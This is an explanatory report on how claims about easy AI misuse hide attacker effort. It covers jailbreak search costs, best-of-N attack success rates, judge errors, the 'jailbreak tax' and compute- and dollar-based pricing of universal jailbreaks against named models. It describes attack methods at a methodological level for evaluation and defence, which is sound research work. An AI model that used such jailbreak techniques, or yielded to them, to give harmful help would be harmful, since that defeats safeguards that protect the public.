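# Hidden attacker effort in claims about how easy it is to misuse AI

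## What effort an attack takes and what a claim of easy misuse counts

Attacker effort is everything an attacker needs to cause a harm, including skill, time, attempts, computing power, money, equipment and access. Papers, test reports and threat assessments about AI often reduce that effort to a phrase, such as that a model's defences fell within minutes, that an attack costs a few dollars, or that a novice could manage it. Such a short phrase can cover only part of the effort, and readers often cannot tell which part. Governments act on such claims. In June 2026 the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, days after its launch. The reason was what Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call an alleged narrow jailbreak.

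### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the people who test them

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set in which the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate filters over questions and answers, verifies users' identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and fixes vulnerabilities as they are discovered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes safeguards that keep dangerous answers from people with access, safeguards that keep people from getting access, and maintenance that keeps both effective over time. An attacker who gets past the refusals may still be banned and then have to spend time getting another account.

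A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking, but some researchers define it more strictly than others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, require success on at least 75% of a domain's test requests. This percentage is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which judges decide that an attack worked within a stated number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires an automatic or trivial way to rewrite any question so that the model gives the answer an unrestricted model would give.

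Most figures on attacker effort come from red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Their working conditions differ from an attacker's. In the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose, for instance, the developer does not ban red-team accounts, because constant bans would interrupt the search. Instead, the developer increases the tester's total time by the delay each ban would have caused. A test without that adjustment would leave out the effort that bans add for an attacker.

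Whether a given amount of effort is a lot depends on the threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what resources and access, and for what goal. The AI Security Institute advises developers to name the attackers whenever they state what their safeguards should achieve. In their imagined case, for example, Clymer and colleagues describe a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt at large-scale harm only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

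The last of the basic terms is uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers who use the word focus on whether the gain creates risk, while researchers on human performance apply it to any measurable improvement. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as a ratio, U, by dividing the performance of people who have the model by that of people who don't. A U of 5 means people do five times as well with the model, but it doesn't show how well they did without it, because a rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 and a rise from 15 to 75 give the same ratio. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has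 given people an ability they lacked.

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends as much on what other tools can do as on the model. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have given an attacker a real advantage. The same discovery scores zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

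### The parts of attacker effort

Someone first has to find or build the attack. Timm and colleagues assembled a toolkit of 67 building blocks, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online communities. They had to rework most of what they collected because developers patch prompts that circulate word for word. Their headline prices don't include that work. They estimate that finding one universal jailbreak with the toolkit costs about $58 for the model Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give only a lower bound of about $14,200 in each domain. They write that for an attacker without their tools, the estimate is "not an absolute price".

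The effort an attack takes also includes failed attempts. Of the 1,000 random combinations they tried, 63 became universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their price includes the queries used on the combinations that failed. Many evaluations are less careful. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) introduces a new efficiency measure because the usual ones average time or queries over successful cases alone. A success rate can also hide failed attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. If the tester allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

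The effort an attack takes includes computing power, and two attacks with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the computation behind different attack strategies can vary by orders of magnitude, because some just fill in a template while others run long searches on a model. They want AI testers to borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the effort an adversary must put in to break a system.

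A word like "novice" conflates two kinds of skill, though a person can have plenty of one and none of the other. The Anthropic scale scores them separately. Skill with AI models helps a person find or reproduce a jailbreak, and skill in the harmful field helps them use the output.

One experienced red-teamer's results give a rough measure of how much skill with models helps an attacker. The red-teamer hand-picked 500 combinations from the FAR.AI toolkit, of which 385 became universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rate was 77% for Grok 4.5, up from about 6% with random search, and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from about 2%. The red-teamer mostly exploited weak points that random search had already exposed, so the skill reduced the number of attempts needed but did not open new routes. No price for these attacks includes the years it took to learn which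 combinations work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap, because its conclusion about non-expert attackers rests on a pipeline that the researchers built and on about 12 million judged responses.

Skill in the harmful field starts with knowing what to ask. Half of the 360 test requests in the FAR.AI study are technically specific, and two subject experts reviewed each of those. An untrained person might never think to ask such questions. But a language model wrote the first drafts, which suggests that a novice could also get help with this step.

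An attacker must also check the output, since a fluent and detailed answer may be wrong. Timm and colleagues graded answers for relevance and usable detail but did not directly assess their accuracy. Under the Anthropic draft, a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if it produces many outputs and an expert has to pick out the few that work, because the attacker is then supplying the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

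After getting an answer from the model, an attacker still has to carry out the harm. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list barriers that some experts still consider serious for novices: getting the equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Hacking can require less additional work, since the model's answer may itself be working software. Red-team exercises rarely measure this additional work in either field. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears.

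### Fixed and per-use effort

Some of this effort is fixed, meaning that someone finds an attack or builds a tool once and later users need not repeat the work. The rest is per-use effort, which recurs every time someone uses the attack. The two can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

Two specialists look for a jailbreak for three weeks, at 40 hours a week each. Their time is worth $100 an hour, so the labour comes to 2 × 3 × 40 × $100 = $24,000. Failed attempts cost another $200 in fees to the model's provider. Once they have the jailbreak, each use of it costs $0.50. Write F for the fixed effort ($24,200), v for the per-use effort ($0.50) and n for the number of people who use the attack once each. The average cost per user is then

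F/n + v

| Users (n) | Share of fixed effort (F/n) | Cost per user (F/n + v) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,200.00 | $24,200.50 |
| 10 | $2,420.00 | $2,420.50 |
| 100 | $242.00 | $242.50 |
| 1,000 | $24.20 | $24.70 |
| 48,400 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Someone who already has a copy of this attack pays 50 cents to use it, but the labour to create it cost $24,000. Either figure can accurately be called the cost of the attack, so a headline that gives one can mislead a reader who takes it for the other. Neither figure helps much until the reader knows how many people are likely to share the attack.

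The formula gives an average that quite possibly nobody pays. If the two specialists post their jailbreak on a forum, they bear the whole $24,200 and the other 999 users pay 50 cents each. The novice described by Clymer and colleagues has at most $30,000 and would have to spend more than four-fifths of it to commission the attack, but almost nothing to copy it. The developer also has some influence over n. If it notices the jailbreak and fixes it after ten people have used it, the average stays at $2,420.50, even though each use adds only 50 cents to the total.

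All of these sums count only what it takes to get an answer from the model. They leave out the time needed to check the answer and the money needed for equipment or materials, and each new user may have to spend that time and money again.

### An attack, a cheap attack and a capable attacker

Reports of easy misuse tend to conflate three claims: that an attack exists, that it takes little effort to repeat, and that a given kind of person can cause harm with it.

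A single success shows that an attack exists. In the invented example, the specialists succeed by the end of their third week, but a success after a year would have shown the same thing. This matters to the developer, who now has a vulnerability to fix, but it shows very little about how many people could carry out the attack.

To show that an attack takes little effort to repeat, a tester has to reuse it on new requests and add up the effort each use takes, including failed attempts. The FAR.AI study partly does this, because a jailbreak counted as universal only after it passed on a domain's full set of 72 requests. Even if each use takes little effort, that doesn't show who knows the method or how long it will keep working.

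A claim about what a person can do with a model needs evidence from people with the stated background attempting the task, or a safe stand-in for it, and from a comparable group attempting it without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely include such a comparison. A result for one kind of person also does not carry over to another. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make skilled attackers more efficient or let people with little prior knowledge attempt things they could not do before.

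An attack that is expensive to repeat isn't necessarily harmless either, because a rich attacker may need it only once. For a well-funded organisation, $24,200.50 may be a small sum.

### Errors in both directions

Leaving out an attacker's effort makes misuse look easier than it is. If the specialists report only the 50 cents they spent, a reader may think anyone with a credit card could do the same, when so far it has taken two people on a professional wage three weeks of work. Leaving out the work that remains after the model answers has the same effect, and for weapons it could hide even more effort.

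Weak testing, by contrast, makes a model seem harder to break than it is, because a tester who gives up early or tries only stock attacks will miss attacks that a more persistent attacker would find. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who designed attacks against 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had said the defences failed at rates near zero. The FAR.AI study may be another example. Its testers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, largely because of their cost, and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that this did not guarantee security. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had since got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

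Testers who overlook sharing also make misuse look harder than it is, because they count the full fixed effort for every attacker, as if each started from nothing. Clymer and colleagues warn that people with no intention of misusing a model may find jailbreaks and pass them on, and that novices may then use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many jailbreakers publish the jailbreaks they find on social media, and they mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. In cases like these n is large, and the relevant effort is closer to v than to F.

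The same cost estimate can be wrong in both directions. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is too low for an attacker who would first have to build the toolkit, and too high for one who gets a finished jailbreak from a friend.

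## Repeated attempts, selected results and what counts as success

Red teams record attempts more often than any other part of attacker effort, but most of that record is lost when they turn it into an attack success rate. To produce the rate, testers pick a set of harmful requests, decide how many attempts each request gets, choose a judge (nearly always a program) to mark the answers, and set a rule for combining the marks from several attempts into one verdict per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure gives the share of an attacker's goals that at least one attempt achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

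The rule for combining the results of repeated attempts determines which attacker effort the reported result leaves out. Researchers use several such rules, often without saying which, and have used the label "top-1" for at least two of them.

| Rule | A request counts as a success if | Effort the rate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | the model's only answer passes the judge | any search that produced the prompt |
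| Best-of-K | at least one of K answers passes | the failed answers and the work of picking out the good one |
| Best prompt for each request | at least one prompt from a collection works | building the collection and trying it on every request |
| Best single prompt overall | the prompt with the highest overall rate works on it | building and testing all the prompts that did worse |

Picking the best prompt also inflates its measured success rate if testers choose and score it on the same requests. Suppose a team has 100 prompts, each with a true success rate of 10%, and tries each one on ten requests. If the results are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one prompt succeeds on at least four. In that case, a team that reports only its best prompt would publish a rate of 40% or more instead of 10%. Testing that prompt again on new requests would expose the error.

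### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts, a number taken from a real study, is 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98. A model that resists 99 attempts in 100 therefore has an attack success rate of 98% by this measure, but an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt works needs 1/p = 100 attempts on average.

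Someone also has to find the good answer among the bad ones, and attack success rates don't include that work. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each output, checking 100 outputs takes about 17 hours.

| Attempts allowed (K) | Chance of at least one success (p = 0.01) | Time to check every output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 50 | 39% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
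| 100 | 63% | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 392 | 98% | 65 hours 20 minutes |

The estimate of ten minutes per output may be too high or too low. If 90 of the 100 outputs are plain refusals, anyone can discard them at a glance, and the expert needs less than two hours to check the other ten. But if the only way to test an answer is to carry it out, each check will take far longer than ten minutes.

The formula also assumes that all requests are equally hard. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 requests. The first has a 1% chance of complying with each request on every attempt, while the second always complies with one request and never with the other 99. Both have a one-shot rate of 1%, but with 392 attempts per request, the first model's rate rises to 98% and the second's stays at 1%.

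*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by letting p follow a statistical distribution across requests. In its model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, and a small α means that many requests are close to impossible. If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts each and p is the same for all of them, only 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, will not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts. With α = 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, the share is 0.5 × 10^−0.4, or about 20%. Using 100 attempts per request, the paper's method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate.

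They also show that a one-shot test can be misleading about which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### Comparing unequal numbers of attempts

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized in January 2026. Huang and colleagues (2023) had tested their own attack and an older one on the open-weight model Llama 2 13B, and reported success rates of 0.89 for theirs and 0.31 for the older one. For the older attack, they ran a 500-step search on each request and then drew a single answer. For their own, they drew eight answers at each of 49 settings of the model's text generation, 392 in all, and a scoring program passed the most promising one to the judge. In effect, they compared a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues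 liken this to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. They suggest that a fairer test would also give the older attack 392 tries, using prompts from different points in its search.

The 0.89 figure omits the effort of producing the other 391 answers, and the 0.31 figure omits the computing power needed for 500 search steps per request.

To find out what had produced the high rate, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each request at each of the 49 settings, using two Llama 2 models. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose as they made the output more random. The added randomness had raised the chance of success for many requests from practically zero to slightly above it, which is enough to get a success in 49 tries.

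Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks do better than repeating the unaltered request. Chu and colleagues (2024) had evaluated 17 jailbreaks, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but had sent each unaltered request only once as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at a high randomness setting, and the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the small gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little.

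Llama 2 dates from 2023, so 0.83 doesn't indicate how a current model would respond. The result does show that if an attack gets 50 attempts, the baseline should too. Otherwise, a reader may credit the jailbreak for a success that came from repetition. The reader may then also misjudge who could carry out the attack, because asking 50 times takes patience but hardly any skill.

A follow-up by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, shows how much even this baseline depends on the judge. They sent each of 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. A judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%. One of the team read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. In another test, on a similarly old model, they changed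 the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks, which reversed their ranking. The first attack's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while the second's rose from 32% to 66%.

### Wrong verdicts and harmless requests

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let a be the true one-shot success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The rate that testers can expect to measure is

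t × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. The judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly but makes different mistakes on each. The measured success rate is 0.46 for the first model, with t = 0.76 and f = 0.16, and 0.60 for the second, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30. The first model looks clearly safer, although the two are equally safe.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms much more damaging. If the judge wrongly counts one answer in 100 as a success, then even a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a measured success rate of 98% after 392 attempts per request, by the same arithmetic as before.

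*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. One of the attacks it studied makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. Four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones, though these were hard cases because the first judge had flagged all of them.

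Judges also miss real successes, which makes misuse look harder than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated verdicts with human ones on 596 answers and reports that three general chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the answers that people had marked as harmful. A classifier built for the task missed only about 3%, but roughly one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. Some disagreement between judges comes from differing definitions rather than error. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that six widely used judges define a successful jailbreak differently, so one can count an answer as a success when another does not.

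A test can overstate how easy misuse is if its requests are harmless, even when every answer is judged correctly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to breach the usage policies of large AI providers. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them when first asked plainly, and 80% or more in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not breach the policies under any reasonable reading. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear breach, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Getting an answer to a harmless request takes one attempt and no skill, so including such requests raises the success rate and makes misuse appear to take less effort.

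### What a rate for current models shows about effort

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives figures for much newer models. The first version, from June 2026, covered Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. Franco used an uncensored open-weight model to generate hundreds of thousands of attempts from 7,826 harmful requests. One program flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies then regraded them. An answer counted only if at least four judges called it harmful. The strongest attack, an automated search that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1.

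These percentages show how many requests succeeded within a fixed budget, but not how much of that budget an attacker needs, partly because an "attempt" in this study can be anything from one message to a long search. In one family of attacks, a single attempt could run eight parallel lines of up to 12 rewrites each, for up to 96 prompts in total. In another, which wraps requests in fixed templates, each attempt was a single message. Of the 46,956 such messages sent to each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (about one in 587) and 17 against Fable 5 (about one in 2,762).

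Similar success rates can also take very different amounts of work to achieve. An attack that sends one reworded message and makes no use of the reply succeeded on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1, nearly as many as the full search, but on only 0.4% against Fable 5. An attacker therefore gains little from the extra work of a search against Fable 5.1 and a great deal against Fable 5. However, Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may partly explain the difference.

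Franco's conclusion that working jailbreaks take little effort and time to find describes only the searches that succeeded, most of which did so in the first or second round. Against Fable 5, about 19 searches failed for every one that worked, and most of them had no early success to end them. It would be just as wrong to assume that every attacker faces 19 failures, because those failures were on other requests. Someone who wants one particular answer may get it in the first round or never get it, and an average over 7,826 requests can't be used to predict which will happen.

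Leaving out the attempts that got no reply also hides attacker effort. In the two attack families that Franco ran against all three models, Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the attempts. Among the attempts it did answer, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. This helps explain why Fable 5 did better, but for an attacker the unanswered attempts are still failures, and on a live service they might also draw attention.

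The revision also shows how much the choice of judges can change a result. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, relied on a majority of three judges and reported success rates for the strongest attack of 11.5% against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Franco later found that one of the three judges had confirmed practically everything it was given. With the five-judge panel, confirmed successes fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. The number of votes required matters even more. For the two attack families that all three models faced, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.4% if all five must agree. For the same set of answers, the stricter rule gives more than seven times as many attempts per success.

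The true rates could be higher than the published ones, because the panel did not review successes that the first program had missed. Rates could also be lower for a deployed product, since Franco did not model output filters or account monitoring. The list of harms is broad and includes medical, legal and financial advice as well as malware. No human expert guided the individual attacks, but people had to build the toolkit, assemble the requests and run the attacker model. Franco gave up one campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

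### Whether a counted success is usable

A judge can count an answer as a successful jailbreak even if it is no use to an attacker. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts answers to jailbreaks into refusing, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. A judge that only checks for refusals would count the last four kinds as successes.

Incorrect answers are the hardest to measure, because few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They took harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, for example by instructing or training a model not to discuss mathematics. Then they used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. If B is the model's accuracy without the refusals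 and J its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

(B − J) / B

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the worst jailbreak it solved only about 8%, a tax of 91%. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes, so the success rate did not show whether the answers were any good. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

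If errors are independent, a tax of T multiplies the average number of answers an attacker needs to get a correct one by 1/(1 − T). A tax of 91% multiplies it by about 11. Unlike the researchers, the attacker has no answer key and must also work out which answer is correct. If the model makes the same mistake every time, asking again doesn't help.

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reported a much smaller tax on stronger models. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and tested them on five sets of biology questions. The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, so the multiplier falls from about 1.5 to 1.08. Weaker models lose more partly because many jailbreaks disguise the question, and these models often fail to work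 out what is being asked. Under the strongest jailbreak, found by automated search, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. That jailbreak also got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the time on the models they protect.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses with jailbreaks in which a second language model rewrites the request, a kind that Zhu and colleagues did not include. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters, so the average includes many attacks that would not get an answer from a protected model. For each jailbreak and question set, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and reported the one with the highest accuracy. They did the same for the unjailbroken model, so the comparison is fair, but an attacker without an answer key would not know which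 of the ten to choose.

Still, the newer result is the better guide for short questions to a strong model. Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are far weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released even stronger models. A risk estimate based on the assumption that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse would now overstate the attacker's effort. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on that assumption when arguing that a model is safe.

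The tax may be higher on longer tasks. The main experiment used only harmless multiple-choice questions, and the tax was higher on those that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. The researchers had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to this setting. An attacker who put more work into adapting them might lose less, but that work would be part of the attacker's effort.

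## Computing power and money: how a price per attack is calculated

Attempts differ so much in size that counting them is a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. In mid-2026, two groups proposed better units. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack requires, and Timm and colleagues estimate its price in dollars. Both measures include failed attempts but leave out the human work done before the first query.

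### Counting operations

To read or write one token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If a text has L tokens and the model has N parameters, processing the text takes about

2NL

operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this to every model that an attack uses: the target, the judge that checks the answers and, in some attacks, a further model that rewrites the prompt. They add up the operations over all attempts.

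A target model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion operations to write an answer of 250 tokens. A template attack, which puts the request into a prewritten frame, requires little more computation from the target than this. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal workings to search for a string of characters that makes it comply. At each step it tries 128 variants and runs one calculation backwards through the model, which together count as 131 passes. If the prompt and string total 100 tokens, each step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 183 trillion operations, more than 50 times as many as writing the answer. A test that allows ten attempts of each kind doesn't account for this difference.

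Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack up to ten attempts per request and stopped at the first success. For a series of budgets up to ten attempts, they recorded the share of requests that had succeeded and the average number of operations per request. Plotting the share against the operations gives a risk-compute curve, which shows how much the success rate rises with more computation. The compute to 50% risk is the average number of operations per request at the smallest budget on the curve that succeeds on at least half of the requests. This average includes failed requests, so the computation per success is up to twice as high.

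| Target model | Attack | Success within ten attempts | Compute to 50% risk (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Template | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Template | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Gradient-based | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Gradient-based | 73% | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 base, 8 billion parameters | Template | 100% | 9.2 |
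| Tulu 3 base, 8 billion parameters | Gradient-based | 100% | 59.3 |

The template attack succeeds almost equally often on both Qwen2.5 models, but it takes 2.8 times as much computation on the larger one. The gradient-based attack takes twenty times as much on the larger model as on the smaller one. Both attacks reached a 100% success rate against the base version of Tulu 3, which has had no safety training, so the difference between them appears only in the operation count, which was more than six times higher for the gradient-based attack.

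Extra safety training can also make a model take more compute to break with one attack and less with another. The researchers compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had received such training. The template attack needed slightly more compute to reach 50% risk on the safety-trained version, 24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2 trillion. The gradient-based attack never reached 50% against the original model but reached it against the safety-trained one at 189 trillion. The compute that the template attack needed on the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Getting help with hacking took much less than getting help with harassment, a difference that an average over all requests doesn't show.

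The absolute totals may be too low. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, by the paper's description, processes about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per verdict. By the 2NL formula, one verdict should take at least 29 trillion operations, more than the entire 8.2 trillion reported for the smallest model. The judge's inputs may have been shorter in practice. If they weren't, the true totals are higher and the gaps between models smaller, because every attempt would include the same large amount of computation for the judge.

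One attack can take many times more computing time than another and still cost very little money. On one graphics processor, running the template attack over 200 requests took half an hour to an hour, and running the gradient-based attack took three to ten hours. If the processor rents for $1 an hour (an invented price), the template attack costs at most half a cent per request and the gradient-based attack at most five cents. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible. That is a sensible goal, but for models this small, even a twentyfold increase in cost would not deter realistic attackers.

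### Work done before the count starts

An operation count includes only the computation done after an attack starts. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, also measure attacks in operations, and they warn that using a table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as an attack with no computation. Two of the automated attacks they tested start from prewritten prompts or strings, so their operation counts leave out the work of producing those.

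The same warning applies to the template attack in the table above. It picks at random from eight disguises that other researchers published in 2023. The 8.2 trillion operations don't include the work of inventing those disguises, testing them and discarding the ones that failed. The gradient-based attack does its searching during the attack itself, so its count includes that work. Part of the difference between the two counts therefore comes from when the work was done.

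Boreiko and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem in practice, because developers are likely to patch ready-made prompts, making them useless against newer models. Some developers do, but *Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. A computing cost near zero is accurate for someone who copies that jailbreak, but it leaves out what the jailbreak took to create.

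The two groups also disagree about whether making an attack require more computation improves security. Boreiko and colleagues tested two filters that block prompts containing improbable text, a common sign of an automated attack. One filter looks up how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in ordinary writing, and the other has the language model estimate how likely the text is. They adapted their strongest attack to each filter and ran it on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B. The attack succeeded on 62% of the requests with either filter, but the median attack took about 52 quadrillion operations with the first and 234 quadrillion with the second.

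If robustness is measured by the computing power an attack requires, the second filter is 4.5 times better. Boreiko and colleagues instead think the extra computing power creates a false sense of security, since a tester with a limited budget may give up before finding attacks that exist.

Which view is right depends largely on whether attackers can reuse the result of a search. If every request needs its own search, the added computation is per-use effort that no attacker can avoid. If one search produces a result that works for everyone, the computation is fixed effort, which soon becomes negligible per use as attackers share the result. An experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues falls between these cases. They searched for strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, where searching takes little computation, and used them on the larger Qwen3 8B. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and further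 searching on the small model barely raised that rate.

### How FAR.AI prices a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues put a price on finding a universal jailbreak, not on getting a single answer. Their imagined attacker has a pool of candidates, each a combination of techniques from FAR.AI's toolkit, and tests them in random order until one proves universal. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

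The price per attempt depends on how many tokens a query uses and what the developer charges for them.

The average number of attempts per candidate is low because the attacker screens candidates before testing them fully. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests. If it succeeds on at least four, the attacker tries it on 95 more, for a total of 103. If 5% of candidates pass the screen, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts.

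The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool. If one candidate in 50 would pass both tests, the attacker tries 50 on average.

The last factor raises the price when the successful candidates are variations on the same idea. It reflects a judgement about attackers in general and doesn't follow from probability. Similarity among the successes doesn't change how soon someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool will find one, but someone with a slightly different pool might lack the one idea that works.

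An invented case shows how the factors combine.

| Factor | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $0.02 |
| Attempts per candidate | 12.75 |
| Candidates tried | 50 |
| Correction for near-duplicates | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of one universal jailbreak | $19.13 |

The formula covers only the search for a jailbreak. Suppose the attacker first spent 40 hours building the toolkit, at $100 an hour. That adds $4,000 and brings the total to about $4,019, or 210 times the calculated price. If the toolkit produces 100 jailbreaks, its share of each falls to $40, which is still twice the price of the search. Using a finished jailbreak costs only about two cents per request.

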